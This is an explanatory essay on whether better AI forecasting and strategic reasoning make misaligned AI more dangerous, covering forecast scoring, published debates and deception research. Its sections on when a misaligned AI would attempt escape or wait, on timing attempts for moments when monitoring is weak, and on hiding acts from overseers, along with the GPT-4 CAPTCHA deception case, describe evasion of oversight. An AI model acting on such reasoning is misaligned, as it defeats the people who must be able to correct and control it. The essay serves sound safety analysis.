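# Does improving AI forecasting and strategic reasoning raise the risk from misaligned AI?

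## Background: AI forecasters, strategic advice and misaligned AI

An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities for future events described in ordinary language. For example, it might give a 30% chance that a bill passes this year, or a 4% chance that two countries go to war. Most AI forecasters consist of a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a scaffold. The scaffold is a program around the model that makes it search the web, split up questions and combine several forecasts.

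Some researchers who worry about advanced AI want to improve AI forecasters and extend them from predicting events to advising on how to respond, because they expect governments and AI companies to face hard decisions soon and get many of them wrong. Others think the same abilities are dangerous because an AI system with goals of its own could use its ability to forecast and plan against the people in charge of it.

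### One forecast, from question to answer

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about forecasting, tried out an AI forecaster in July 2026 and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know how likely it was to succeed. That question is too vague for a forecaster because people could disagree about what counts as success, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040.

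The question went to a system from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. After two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents (copies of the model that each do part of the research), gone through 16 websites, and was checking whether a certain kind of air-cleaning technology could spread to ordinary homes by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system answered 7%, with an explanation and a list of 212 sources.

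According to the explanation, several things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed. Even the COVID lockdowns reduced rhinoviruses, the most common cause, only modestly. Under the project's own roadmap, its products were at least five to seven years away, which left little time for trials, approval and mass use. People might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The United States also keeps no routine count of colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate even if it happened. This matters because a forecaster has to answer the question as worded, and so has to allow for the chance that nobody can establish the answer.

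Alexander then asked a second system, from the company Preseen, which gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, said 5 to 10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was read. The three answers are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because all three forecasters could have relied on the same published pessimism about cold vaccines, and nobody can check the answer before 2040. The difference in price is easier to establish. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question like this.

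### How to score a forecaster

A single forecast of 7% can hardly be proved wrong, because even if colds do halve by 2040, things with a 7% chance sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions with known answers. Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania professor whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that good forecasting depends on calibration and resolution (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

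A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Resolution is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated but have no resolution. Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. Ann knows only this overall rate, so she gives every event a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Ben gives 40 of the events a 60% chance, and 24 of them happen. He gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them happen. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts show which events are more likely.

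The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, rewards both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here is a forecaster with three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates this month? | 0.9 | 1 (yes) | 0.01 |
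| Will the minister resign by June? | 0.2 | 0 (no) | 0.04 |
| Will the strike end this week? | 0.6 | 0 (no) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Nearly all of it comes from the strike. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.

When a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, as Ann and Ben do, the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen. Here 30 of the 100 events happen, so that term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ann and Ben both have zero calibration error. Ann also has zero resolution, so Ann scores 0.21. Ben's resolution is the average squared distance between Ben's probabilities and the overall rate, which is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06, so Ben scores 0.21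 − 0.06 = 0.15.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026). Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% to look decisive gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, a forecaster who believes p and says f expects a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. If the score used the plain gap instead, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

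In March 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasters with people and adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. The best AI systems scored 0.103 (lower is better). Kučinskas and colleagues make the superforecasters' score easier to interpret by taking its square root, about 0.29. A person who gave a 71% chance to everything that happened and 29% to everything that did not would get the same score. The best AI systems have since drawn roughly level with the best people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Wilson found professional forecasters ahead, but by a margin too small to be significant.

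### What strategic advice adds

The donors behind the cold project could put their money into nasal sprays, vaccines or cleaner indoor air. To choose, they need conditional forecasts as well as a forecast of 7%. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another event or action occurs, such as the chance that colds halve if the money goes to sprays, which donors could compare with the chance if it goes to vaccines. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar distinction between forecasting tools, which cover what will probably happen, and planning tools, which cover what would follow from one action rather than another.

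Conditional forecasts can still mislead an adviser, who has to estimate the effect of the action itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from American politics. A forecaster might correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because an economy that was already bad would help them win. It would not follow that their victory harms the economy. The donors could make the same mistake. Projects that attract a second round of funding tend to be the ones already going well, so colds could look more likely to halve "if funding doubles" even if the extra money achieves nothing.

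Strategic competence is skill at choosing actions that achieve a goal when others also act and respond. If a charity starts developing a medical spray, for example, a vaccine company might drop its own research, regulators might ask for longer trials, and the public might not use the spray. Strategic competence includes anticipating such responses, thinking of options that nobody had listed, and changing the plan when someone does something unexpected.

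Forethought sketches a tool of this sort. The user describes a situation and a proposed intervention. The program identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions, like players in a roleplaying game, while a "game master" system judges the consequences. It runs the simulation hundreds of times, then reports which outcomes recur and where a small change would greatly alter the result. Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible, but says good feedback is harder to get than in forecasting because nobody can check a long-range scenario until the period it describes.

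In all of this the goal comes from the user. The skill would serve a different goal just as well.

### Misaligned AI and its overseers

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Having a goal here means that the system steers toward some outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first. It does not imply feelings or malice.

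A language model can develop goals its developers did not intend because they do not write its goals into it directly. They train the model by adjusting its internal numbers to make behavior that scores well more likely, and more than one goal can earn the same score. For example, developers who want a customer-service system to solve problems might train it on customers' ratings, and it might learn to pursue high ratings instead. The two goals usually lead to the same behavior, but a system that pursues ratings might falsely promise a refund if that also earns five stars.

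Detecting this depends on the system's overseers, the people and institutions that train, test, deploy and govern it. They include the developer's staff, the business that uses the system, outside testers and regulators.

The danger also depends on what the system can do. A weak version of the customer-service system makes false promises to every customer. Complaints arrive within days, and the developer retrains it. A more able version with the same goal might plan around its overseers by predicting which conversations they will review and making false promises only in the others. A very able system whose goals match its overseers' intentions poses no danger of this kind, though people could still misuse it.

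Loss of control is at the far end of this scale. In this outcome, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is very costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks, including this one, with contributions from over 100 experts. It links loss of control to misalignment, which it defines as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider it implausible.

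In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden distinguishes the knowledge that developers can use for their own goals from the knowledge that an AI system can use for its goals. The two can differ. For example, a system trained to predict share prices might learn powerful methods of analysis, while its developers see only the predicted prices. A model's latent capability is what it could do for its own ends, whether or not people can get it to do the same for theirs.

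### Who wants better AI forecasters and strategists

Finnveden argues that hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to take over, but many powerful people underestimate the risk, so most of it comes from "unforced errors". If they held well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half. This view is behind Forethought's interest in AI tools for forecasting and strategic advice. Forethought adds that AI progress may become too fast for people to follow without help. It also warns that the same tools could serve schemers, or let those who can pay for the best foresight outmaneuver everyone else. Its best guess is that building the tools does more good than harm, but it says this judgment is worth revisiting.

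The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, approaches forecasting through the study of human judgment. It runs ForecastBench, asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, and produces conditional forecasts of which policies would reduce such dangers. These human forecasts are slow and expensive. With a good AI forecaster, an official could ask their exact question and get an answer the same day. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, hopes for something more ambitious in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*: a strategically competent AI might recognize that letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves is too dangerous, and help persuade people to pause.

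One reader objected in the comments under Dai's post that a misaligned AI would need foresight, planning and a grasp of its own situation to outmaneuver its overseers, so improving these abilities makes any failure of alignment more dangerous. Some reply that these abilities come with general capability anyway, so deliberate work on them adds little danger. Others reply that the abilities help overseers more than they help AI systems.

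## The argument that better strategy helps a misaligned AI

The objection to improving AI forecasting and strategy depends on four premises.

1. To outmaneuver people, an AI system needs foresight, planning and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is, how people train and use it, and what circumstances it is in now).
2. Work on forecasting and strategic advice builds these abilities.
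3. Without that work, the abilities would come later or be weaker.
4. A misaligned AI would gain more from them than its overseers would.

If the first three claims are true, the work makes a misaligned AI more dangerous. It could still be worth doing if it helped overseers even more, so the objection also depends on the fourth claim.

Outmaneuvering people takes some foresight, almost by definition. How much is an empirical question, because other abilities might partly replace it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts self-replication among the prerequisites for evading human control, and a system that could copy itself onto thousands of outside computers might need only a rough idea of what its overseers would do next. The premise would be doubtful if models with poor foresight evaded their overseers about as often as models with good foresight. It would also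 be weaker if foresight stopped helping beyond a modest level, for instance because some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict.

It is easier to test whether forecasting work builds the dangerous abilities. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts a particular overseer, makes plans and recognizes when it is being tested, then train it on forecasting questions and measure again. If only its forecasts improved, the premise would be false. The premise could also be true of only some abilities. A model might get much better at predicting elections without learning anything about how its developer reviews its conversations.

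No experiment can directly show what would have happened without deliberate work on AI forecasting. The best available evidence comes from models that nobody trained to forecast. If their forecasts improve about as fast as their general capability, that work adds little and the objection to it is much weaker.

Researchers can partly test whether better forecasting helps a misaligned AI or its overseers more. They could give the same AI forecaster to a model that tries to take a harmful action undetected and to the monitors that try to catch it. If the monitors then caught the model more often than when neither side had the forecaster, overseers would have gained more, at least in that setting. But the overall balance also depends on how likely future AI systems are to be misaligned, which researchers can't settle by experimenting on current models.

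### Strategy as the missing ability

The worry is older than today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is strategizing, which the AI would use to reach distant goals and overcome opposition. The others are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, doing technological research and making money.

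According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, an AI might use some skills to build others, as when one with strong AI research skills gives itself social skills. It might give itself strategic skills in the same way, in which case withholding them would only delay it. The superpowers on Bostrom's list are also relative to the abilities of other agents nearby. An AI that plans brilliantly has less of an advantage over people with brilliant advisers, so the list doesn't settle whether improving everyone's strategy is good or bad.

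The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models also mentions these abilities. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that companies should consider as possible sources of serious risk. A separate entry covers a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether it can tell that someone is testing it. The list is weak support for the objection. It has 14 entries, including the ability to process images and video, and the chapter's description of loss of control mentions deception and a model's reasoning about itself, but not forecasting or planning.

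*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) proposed building AI systems for high-level strategic analysis, to answer questions such as which public companies should fire their chief executives. One reader responded with a stronger version of the worry. The reader feared that strategic ability would be "the last step" before an AI powerful enough to take over the world, so that working on it might bring such an AI closer. The reader preferred more passive systems that could replace academia as the main judge of what is known.

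Gooen called this view "strategic determinism" and tried to explain it in five steps. In his account, strategic thinking is the main bottleneck in AI progress. It is uncertain when or whether AI will master it. Human choices could greatly speed this up or delay it. Soon after AI masters it, humanity's fate is more or less set. The gain in capability would be very large, mainly because AI systems could then improve themselves, so a company with sole access would probably gain a decisive advantage.

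Gooen found this story "too clean" and expected AI systems to improve at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited effects along the way. A company with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective per year. Much of the work of building a large program involves narrower problems, such as keeping track of enough context, and AI systems can learn to solve these by training on programming tasks, without being good at strategy in general. Gooen also expected some systems to make a lot of money at coding or finance but have poor judgment about most other things.

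These figures are guesses about companies in a market. A company gains a little from each of many decisions, whereas a misaligned AI might need to predict its overseers correctly only once. Still, the record since then fits Gooen's picture better than the reader's. AI forecasters have gradually improved to roughly the level of the best human forecasters, and no takeover has followed. Forecasting is only part of strategy, though, so AI could still lack the other parts that a takeover would require.

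The reader's worry also doesn't depend on all five steps. A takeover may require many abilities, none of them dangerous until the others are in place. Strategy could be the last of these to develop, and so the one that makes a takeover possible, even if it isn't the main bottleneck in AI progress.

Another argument in Gooen's post may help the objection more than it hurts it. Gooen thinks better strategic advice would change the world slowly because few people care about accurate analysis. Organizations often ignore forecasts even when they bear on a decision, and many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, which good advice doesn't fix. This makes a sudden transformation less likely, but it also means that overseers might get little from better advice, while a misaligned AI wouldn't have to win anyone's trust before using its own forecasts.

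Gooen proposes to reduce the danger by going slowly. Gooen thinks an AI adviser twice as good as the best human intellectuals would probably be safe and could help people decide what to do next, but one a hundred times as good might not be, especially if it arrived quickly. Gooen would also build systems that are slow, expensive and heavily restricted, with little power to act. This would limit what the adviser itself could do, but it would do less to stop other developers from using the same methods to train systems that do act.

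### Wei Dai's condition

Dai's February 2026 proposal is meant for people who are fairly confident that AI systems near the human level will be aligned but worry about what comes after. They might fear that nobody will know how to align a far more capable system, or that humanity will get some deep philosophical question wrong on the way. Dai had earlier hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy, so that aligned ones could help align the next generation, but came to think this might be too hard.

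High-level strategy has some of the same difficulties. People get little feedback from reality on whether a grand strategy was right, so training depends on human judgment. But Dai thinks high-level strategy may be significantly easier, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because it builds on smaller-scale strategy, which is easier to train. Dai wants AI systems that are good at strategy to help people arrange a worldwide pause in AI self-improvement, whereas other writers have proposed that the systems refuse to do the research.

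Dai concedes that the plan could backfire, because better strategy would make it easier for the near-human systems to take over if they turn out to be misaligned. The case for the plan therefore depends heavily on how likely misalignment is. Two people who agree about everything else, including how much a strategically competent AI would help with a pause, could still disagree about the plan if one puts the chance of misalignment at 5% and the other at 50%.

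Some readers also doubted the benefit. One pointed out that many strategically competent people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. AI systems might eventually have that power, but this reader expected that in most cases they would have got it by taking over. Another thought a moderately misaligned system would be far worse with good strategy than without it, but expected strategic competence to improve regardless of what anyone did.

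### What deception requires

A misaligned AI could avoid correction by deceiving its overseers. Researchers have tried to list the abilities this takes. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, to avoid deciding whether a model has intentions. Roughly, a system deceives someone if its output leads them to a belief that differs from the system's own, and they then act on that belief in a way that benefits the system.

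Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, separate deception that serves a goal from misleading output that is a side effect of training. Suppose a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety, and this is false. The model may simply lack the facts. It may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns better ratings. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user in the conversation, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call only the last of these strategic deception, and say it requires situational awareness, goal-directed behavior and theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. Chen and colleagues give a longer list:

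| Ability | How it could help a system deceive its overseers | Also required by Shi and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Hiding its weaknesses and avoiding behavior that invites intervention | No |
| World modeling | Predicting what would follow from each possible action | No |
| Theory of mind | Working out what overseers believe and what would reassure them | Yes |
| Situational awareness | Behaving well in training and differently in real use | Yes |
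| Long-term planning | Keeping a false story consistent over a long period | No |
| Strategic reasoning | Comparing plans by how others would respond | No |
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing the same aim across many steps | Yes |
| Persuasion and tool use | Carrying out the deception | No |

Work on forecasting most directly affects world modeling, while work on strategic advice most directly affects planning and strategic reasoning. Neither necessarily makes a system more goal-directed. For example, an AI forecaster that answers one question and stops may model the world well without pursuing any goals.

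The lists give limited support to the claim that outmaneuvering people takes foresight and planning. They come from reviews of existing studies and arguments, not from experiments that weakened one ability and tested whether deception disappeared, so they can't show how much more deception to expect from a given improvement in foresight. Some deception also seems to need very little foresight. In an early test, GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) by pretending to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 needed some idea of what the person would believe, but hardly any ability to predict events.

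The objection mainly concerns AI deceiving evaluators and developers, and there is also less evidence about this than about AI deceiving users. Shi and colleagues looked at 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, for deceptive output and found that 76% tested whether models mislead users, 16% whether they mislead evaluators, and 6% whether they mislead developers or the training process.

Chen and colleagues say that a system needs an incentive and a trigger as well as ability. The incentive could be a goal it picked up from a badly designed reward, and the trigger could be a gap in supervision. To limit dangerous abilities, they suggest giving a system only the tools it needs and adding checks before risky actions. Neither requires the system to be a worse forecaster. They also say that a capable, misaligned system may stay quiet until a trigger reduces what it expects to lose by deceiving. Its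 skill at estimating that loss then matters a great deal.

### When a misaligned AI would act or wait

Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned AI can either keep complying with its overseers or try to escape their control. Judged by its own goal, compliance is worth 10, a successful escape 100 and a failed one 0. If it estimates its chance of success at q, the expected value of trying is 100q, so it tries only if q is above 10%. Real models may not weigh their options this neatly, but any system that compares a gamble with a safe alternative has some such threshold.

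Now suppose the true chance of success is 2%. An overconfident AI that puts it at 15% expects a payoff of 15 from trying, so it tries. It fails 98% of the time, and people then learn that the AI is misaligned while they can still do something about it. A calibrated AI puts the chance at 2% and expects a payoff of only 2, so it complies. Its overseers lose that early warning because they see only a cooperative system.

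Getting this warning is risky, however, because the overconfident AI still succeeds 2% of the time. If ten such systems each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A failed attempt also helps only if people respond to it, and it helps little if they patch the particular loophole but leave the AI's goal in place.

The calibrated AI may still try later. As its abilities grow or people give it more access, its true chance of success might rise from 2% to 12%, which would make trying worth more than complying. The first attempt that people see would then be six times as likely to succeed as the overconfident system's. An AI with foresight might wait even longer. If it expected a 60% chance of success next year, waiting would be better than trying now at 12%, as long as it had more than a 20% chance of reaching next year with its goal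 and opportunity intact, because 20% of 60% is 12%.

On the other hand, if people keep the true chance below 10% for good, a calibrated AI never tries. The overconfident one can't be relied on to behave, however strong its overseers' defenses are, because it misjudges them. Calibration therefore makes deterrence work, but it also removes the opposite mistake, in which an AI fails to notice that it could win:

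| True chance of success | The AI's estimate | What it does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | Tries | It usually fails, and people get a warning |
| 2% | 2% | Complies | Nothing, and people get no warning |
| 30% | 5% | Complies | It misses a good opportunity |
| 30% | 30% | Tries | It succeeds three times in ten |

So better calibration makes an attempt less likely where defenses are strong and more likely where they are weak.

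Resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, makes the overseers' task harder. Say there are 100 possible moments to try, 90 with a 2% chance of success and 10 with a 42% chance. An AI that knows only the average gives every moment a 6% chance. It is perfectly calibrated and never tries. An AI that can tell the moments apart waits for one of the ten good ones. To deter it, overseers have to keep its chance below 10% at every moment, including on holidays and during computer failures, not just on average.

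Overseers can also change the threshold. If compliance is worth C to the AI, success S and failure F, it tries only when its estimated chance of success is above (C − F)/(S − F). Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. Raising the value of compliance from 10 to 30 then raises the threshold from 10% to 30%. If compliance stays at 10, lowering the value of failure to −50 raises the threshold to 40%. The threshold can also fall to zero, because an AI that expects its overseers to replace it tomorrow whatever it does may value compliance no more than failure, and then any chance of success is enough.

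## Whether better foresight gives a decisive advantage

A misaligned AI needs some foresight to outmaneuver its overseers, but the benefit of more foresight may level off at about the skill of a good human forecaster. If it does, improving AI forecasters beyond their current level adds little to the danger.

### Strategically superhuman agents

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), benwr, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried to identify the abilities that would let AI systems permanently take control from humanity. Benwr thinks the danger point is a "strategically superhuman" agent, one that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills involved are those of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, who predict what others will do, persuade them, build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years while adjusting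 to events.

The definition covers action as well as reasoning, so whether an agent meets it depends partly on the agent's circumstances. An AI in a sealed simulation has no strategic power, however well it thinks. Gooen objected in the comments that a clever agent with little money, running on a laptop, wouldn't defeat humanity. benwr agreed, and said such an agent isn't strategically superhuman until it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen still doubted that those groups are very powerful without a lot of money, but accepted that an AI with $10 billion and better strategy than people could do a fair amount of damage.

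This threshold differs from artificial general intelligence, which usually means matching people at nearly every mental task. An agent could pass benwr's threshold without being able to solve a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay someone else to do it. In principle, a system could also become very good at AI research but remain a poor strategist because it had little practice dealing with people, though benwr doubts this would happen.

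The threshold also rises when people have good AI tools, because they become harder to beat. Another reader wondered whether humanity could keep raising the threshold fast enough that AI wouldn't reach it. benwr thought this possible but didn't rely on it, because AI systems could use most of the same tools.

By this definition, an AI forecaster that outperforms every human but has no money, allies or freedom to act is far below the threshold. Better foresight would matter most to a system that already had those things.

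### Why long-range planning might not pay

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that can plan over years, but they doubt that it would beat humanity.

Barak and Edelman argue that people resisting a misaligned AI would have AI tools of their own, unlike a person playing unaided against a chess program. These tools could have short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, where people can judge the result on its merits. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a country's income over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until they have tried it. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and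 AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They say that for AI to take over, systems with long-term goals would have to be far more powerful than people using AI that has short-term goals.

Barak and Edelman think the all-AI firm would have little advantage because the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every three days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown 100-fold. That takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise add only about ten doublings, or 30 days. Beyond that point, the best forecaster does no better than someone who quotes the average for the season. They expect skill to run into a similar limit in companies and countries,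 though they don't claim that these are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

Barak and Edelman also compare the scores of Swedish men in different jobs on the army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament 0.7, while doctors scored 1.2. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

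This evidence is weak. The scores show which people get a job but not how well they do it. Among chief executives, the scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. Some readers also replied that the differences between people are small compared with how far AI might exceed them all. One of the two writers conceded that a much greater intelligence might lead differently, but saw no evidence that it would.

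They also argue that long tasks are hard to train on. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, then 60% of ten-step attempts reach the reward but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do, so on long tasks the system would rarely get a reward to learn from. This obstacle has held AI back less than one might have expected in 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists training by reward and software that lets models act as agents among the methods that have kept working.

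The argument from chaos has held up better, but good plans don't always need long-range forecasts. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's weather if they get a fresh forecast each morning and can change course. A misaligned AI could revise its plans this way. People with short-term AI tools could do the same, as Barak and Edelman argue, but only if they use the tools as diligently as the AI does.

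If Barak and Edelman are right, a deceptive AI would be one more power-seeker in a world that already has many. It could still do harm, as human power-seekers do, but it would not dominate everyone else.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because the outcomes depend partly on chance, and that trained people are already close to the lowest error possible.

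The expected Brier score of a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the event's true chance. The first term is irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster's skill. For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.01. Even a large gain in skill may therefore barely change the score. But a small improvement in score can be very useful, because the difference between 60% and 70% could decide whether a gamble is worth taking.

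The amount of irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster can find out. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is a 50–50 guess only to people who can't see it. An AI with access to its developer's internal messages might predict the developer's decisions much better than any outsider, even if it is no more skilled at forecasting.

Reeves (2026), in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, agrees that forecasting has a low ceiling. A 2010 study by Reeves and several coauthors found that prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on films' box office revenue. Reeves thinks most things are about as hard to predict as next month's weather and expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting. But Reeves expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, so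 a low ceiling in forecasting would be little reassurance about the danger from AI in general.

But sports may be a poor guide to politics, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander points out that sports markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, whereas professionals answering mostly geopolitical questions on the forecasting site Metaculus beat it by 0.13. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

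To estimate how far, he assumed that AI would improve on people by as much as earlier advances had improved on their predecessors. One comparison was the step from simple models to prediction markets, and the most optimistic was the progress of chess programs since they overtook people. If a market gave 50% to an event that then happened, the AI would, on average, have given it between 54% and 62%.

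An average difference of four points can hide much larger differences on individual questions. Suppose half of a set of such events happen, and a calibrated forecaster gives 64% to half of the set and 36% to the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so their average forecast is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. That is only four points above the market's 50%, but the forecaster correctly disagrees with the market by 14 points on every question.

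People also seem to be further from the limit on some subjects than on others. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did, which suggests that better forecasts were possible. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed an earlier scenario of AI development up to 2026 and found that its technical forecasts had mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. Even if there is little room to improve on human forecasts of elections, there may be more room on other subjects a misaligned AI might want to predict.

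### What parity does and doesn't settle

These views imply different futures for AI forecasters:

| View | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI levels off near trained people on geopolitics | A clear, lasting lead over human teams with simple tools |
| Barak and Edelman | AI's lead shrinks as the horizon grows | A large lead on events many years away |
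| Reeves | AI becomes slightly better than people | A large lead on most kinds of question |
| Alexander (70% likely) | AI goes far beyond people | Scores that stop rising near the human level |

benwr's definition implies nothing so specific, because an agent might become strategically superhuman through persuasion and resources while forecasting no better than the best people.

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best people. That refutes the older view that language models are the wrong tool for forecasting, which de Neufville (2026) had held a year earlier and gave up in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. But parity alone can't show whether AI has reached a ceiling or will surpass people, since AI would reach the human level in either case. In Wilson's tournaments, the bots nearly closed a wide gap within a year and then barely improved for a season, which could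 reflect either a ceiling or ordinary noise.

AI forecasters might also have matched human forecasters by copying them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system did as well as the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. A forecaster that relies on the crowd will tend to stop improving when it is about as accurate as the crowd, even where much better forecasts are possible. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but the possibility is real. The company also points out that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term. So they can't test what Barak and Edelman expect over many years.

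An AI that forecasts as well as superforecasters may already have an advantage over most overseers, who are not superforecasters and seldom consult any. Alexander suspects that further gains in accuracy matter less than getting decision-makers to listen to forecasts at all.

### Speed, copies and small edges

Even an AI that forecasts no better than the best people needs only minutes for work that takes a human team weeks. In a fast-changing situation, it could update its plan many times before the team had updated theirs once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed rarely matters outside constrained settings such as games. Overseers can also reduce the advantage of speed, for instance by requiring a day's delay and a second person's approval before an AI system moves money or changes its own code.

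Narayanan and Kapoor add that institutions and regulations delay the use of AI in high-stakes work, often by decades. These delays would help keep a misaligned AI out of powerful positions, but they could also leave overseers without the AI tools that Barak and Edelman expect them to have.

Averaging forecasts from many copies of a model improves accuracy only modestly, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean they always err together. Averaging n copies leaves a fraction 0.8 + 0.2/n of the error variance (the average squared error, if the errors average out to zero), so a hundred copies remove only about a fifth of it. A hundred copies can, however, work on a hundred different questions at once.

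Small edges add up over many decisions. If one side has a 54% chance of winning each of a series of equally important, independent contests, it has about a 79% chance of winning most of 101 contests and more than a 99% chance of winning most of 1,001. The risk of discovery also adds up when the acts must stay hidden. If each hidden act carries an independent 1% risk of discovery, overseers have a 64% chance of discovering at least one of 101 acts. Repetition therefore favors an AI whose individual acts look legitimate, such as trading or winning customers, over one that has to hide each act.

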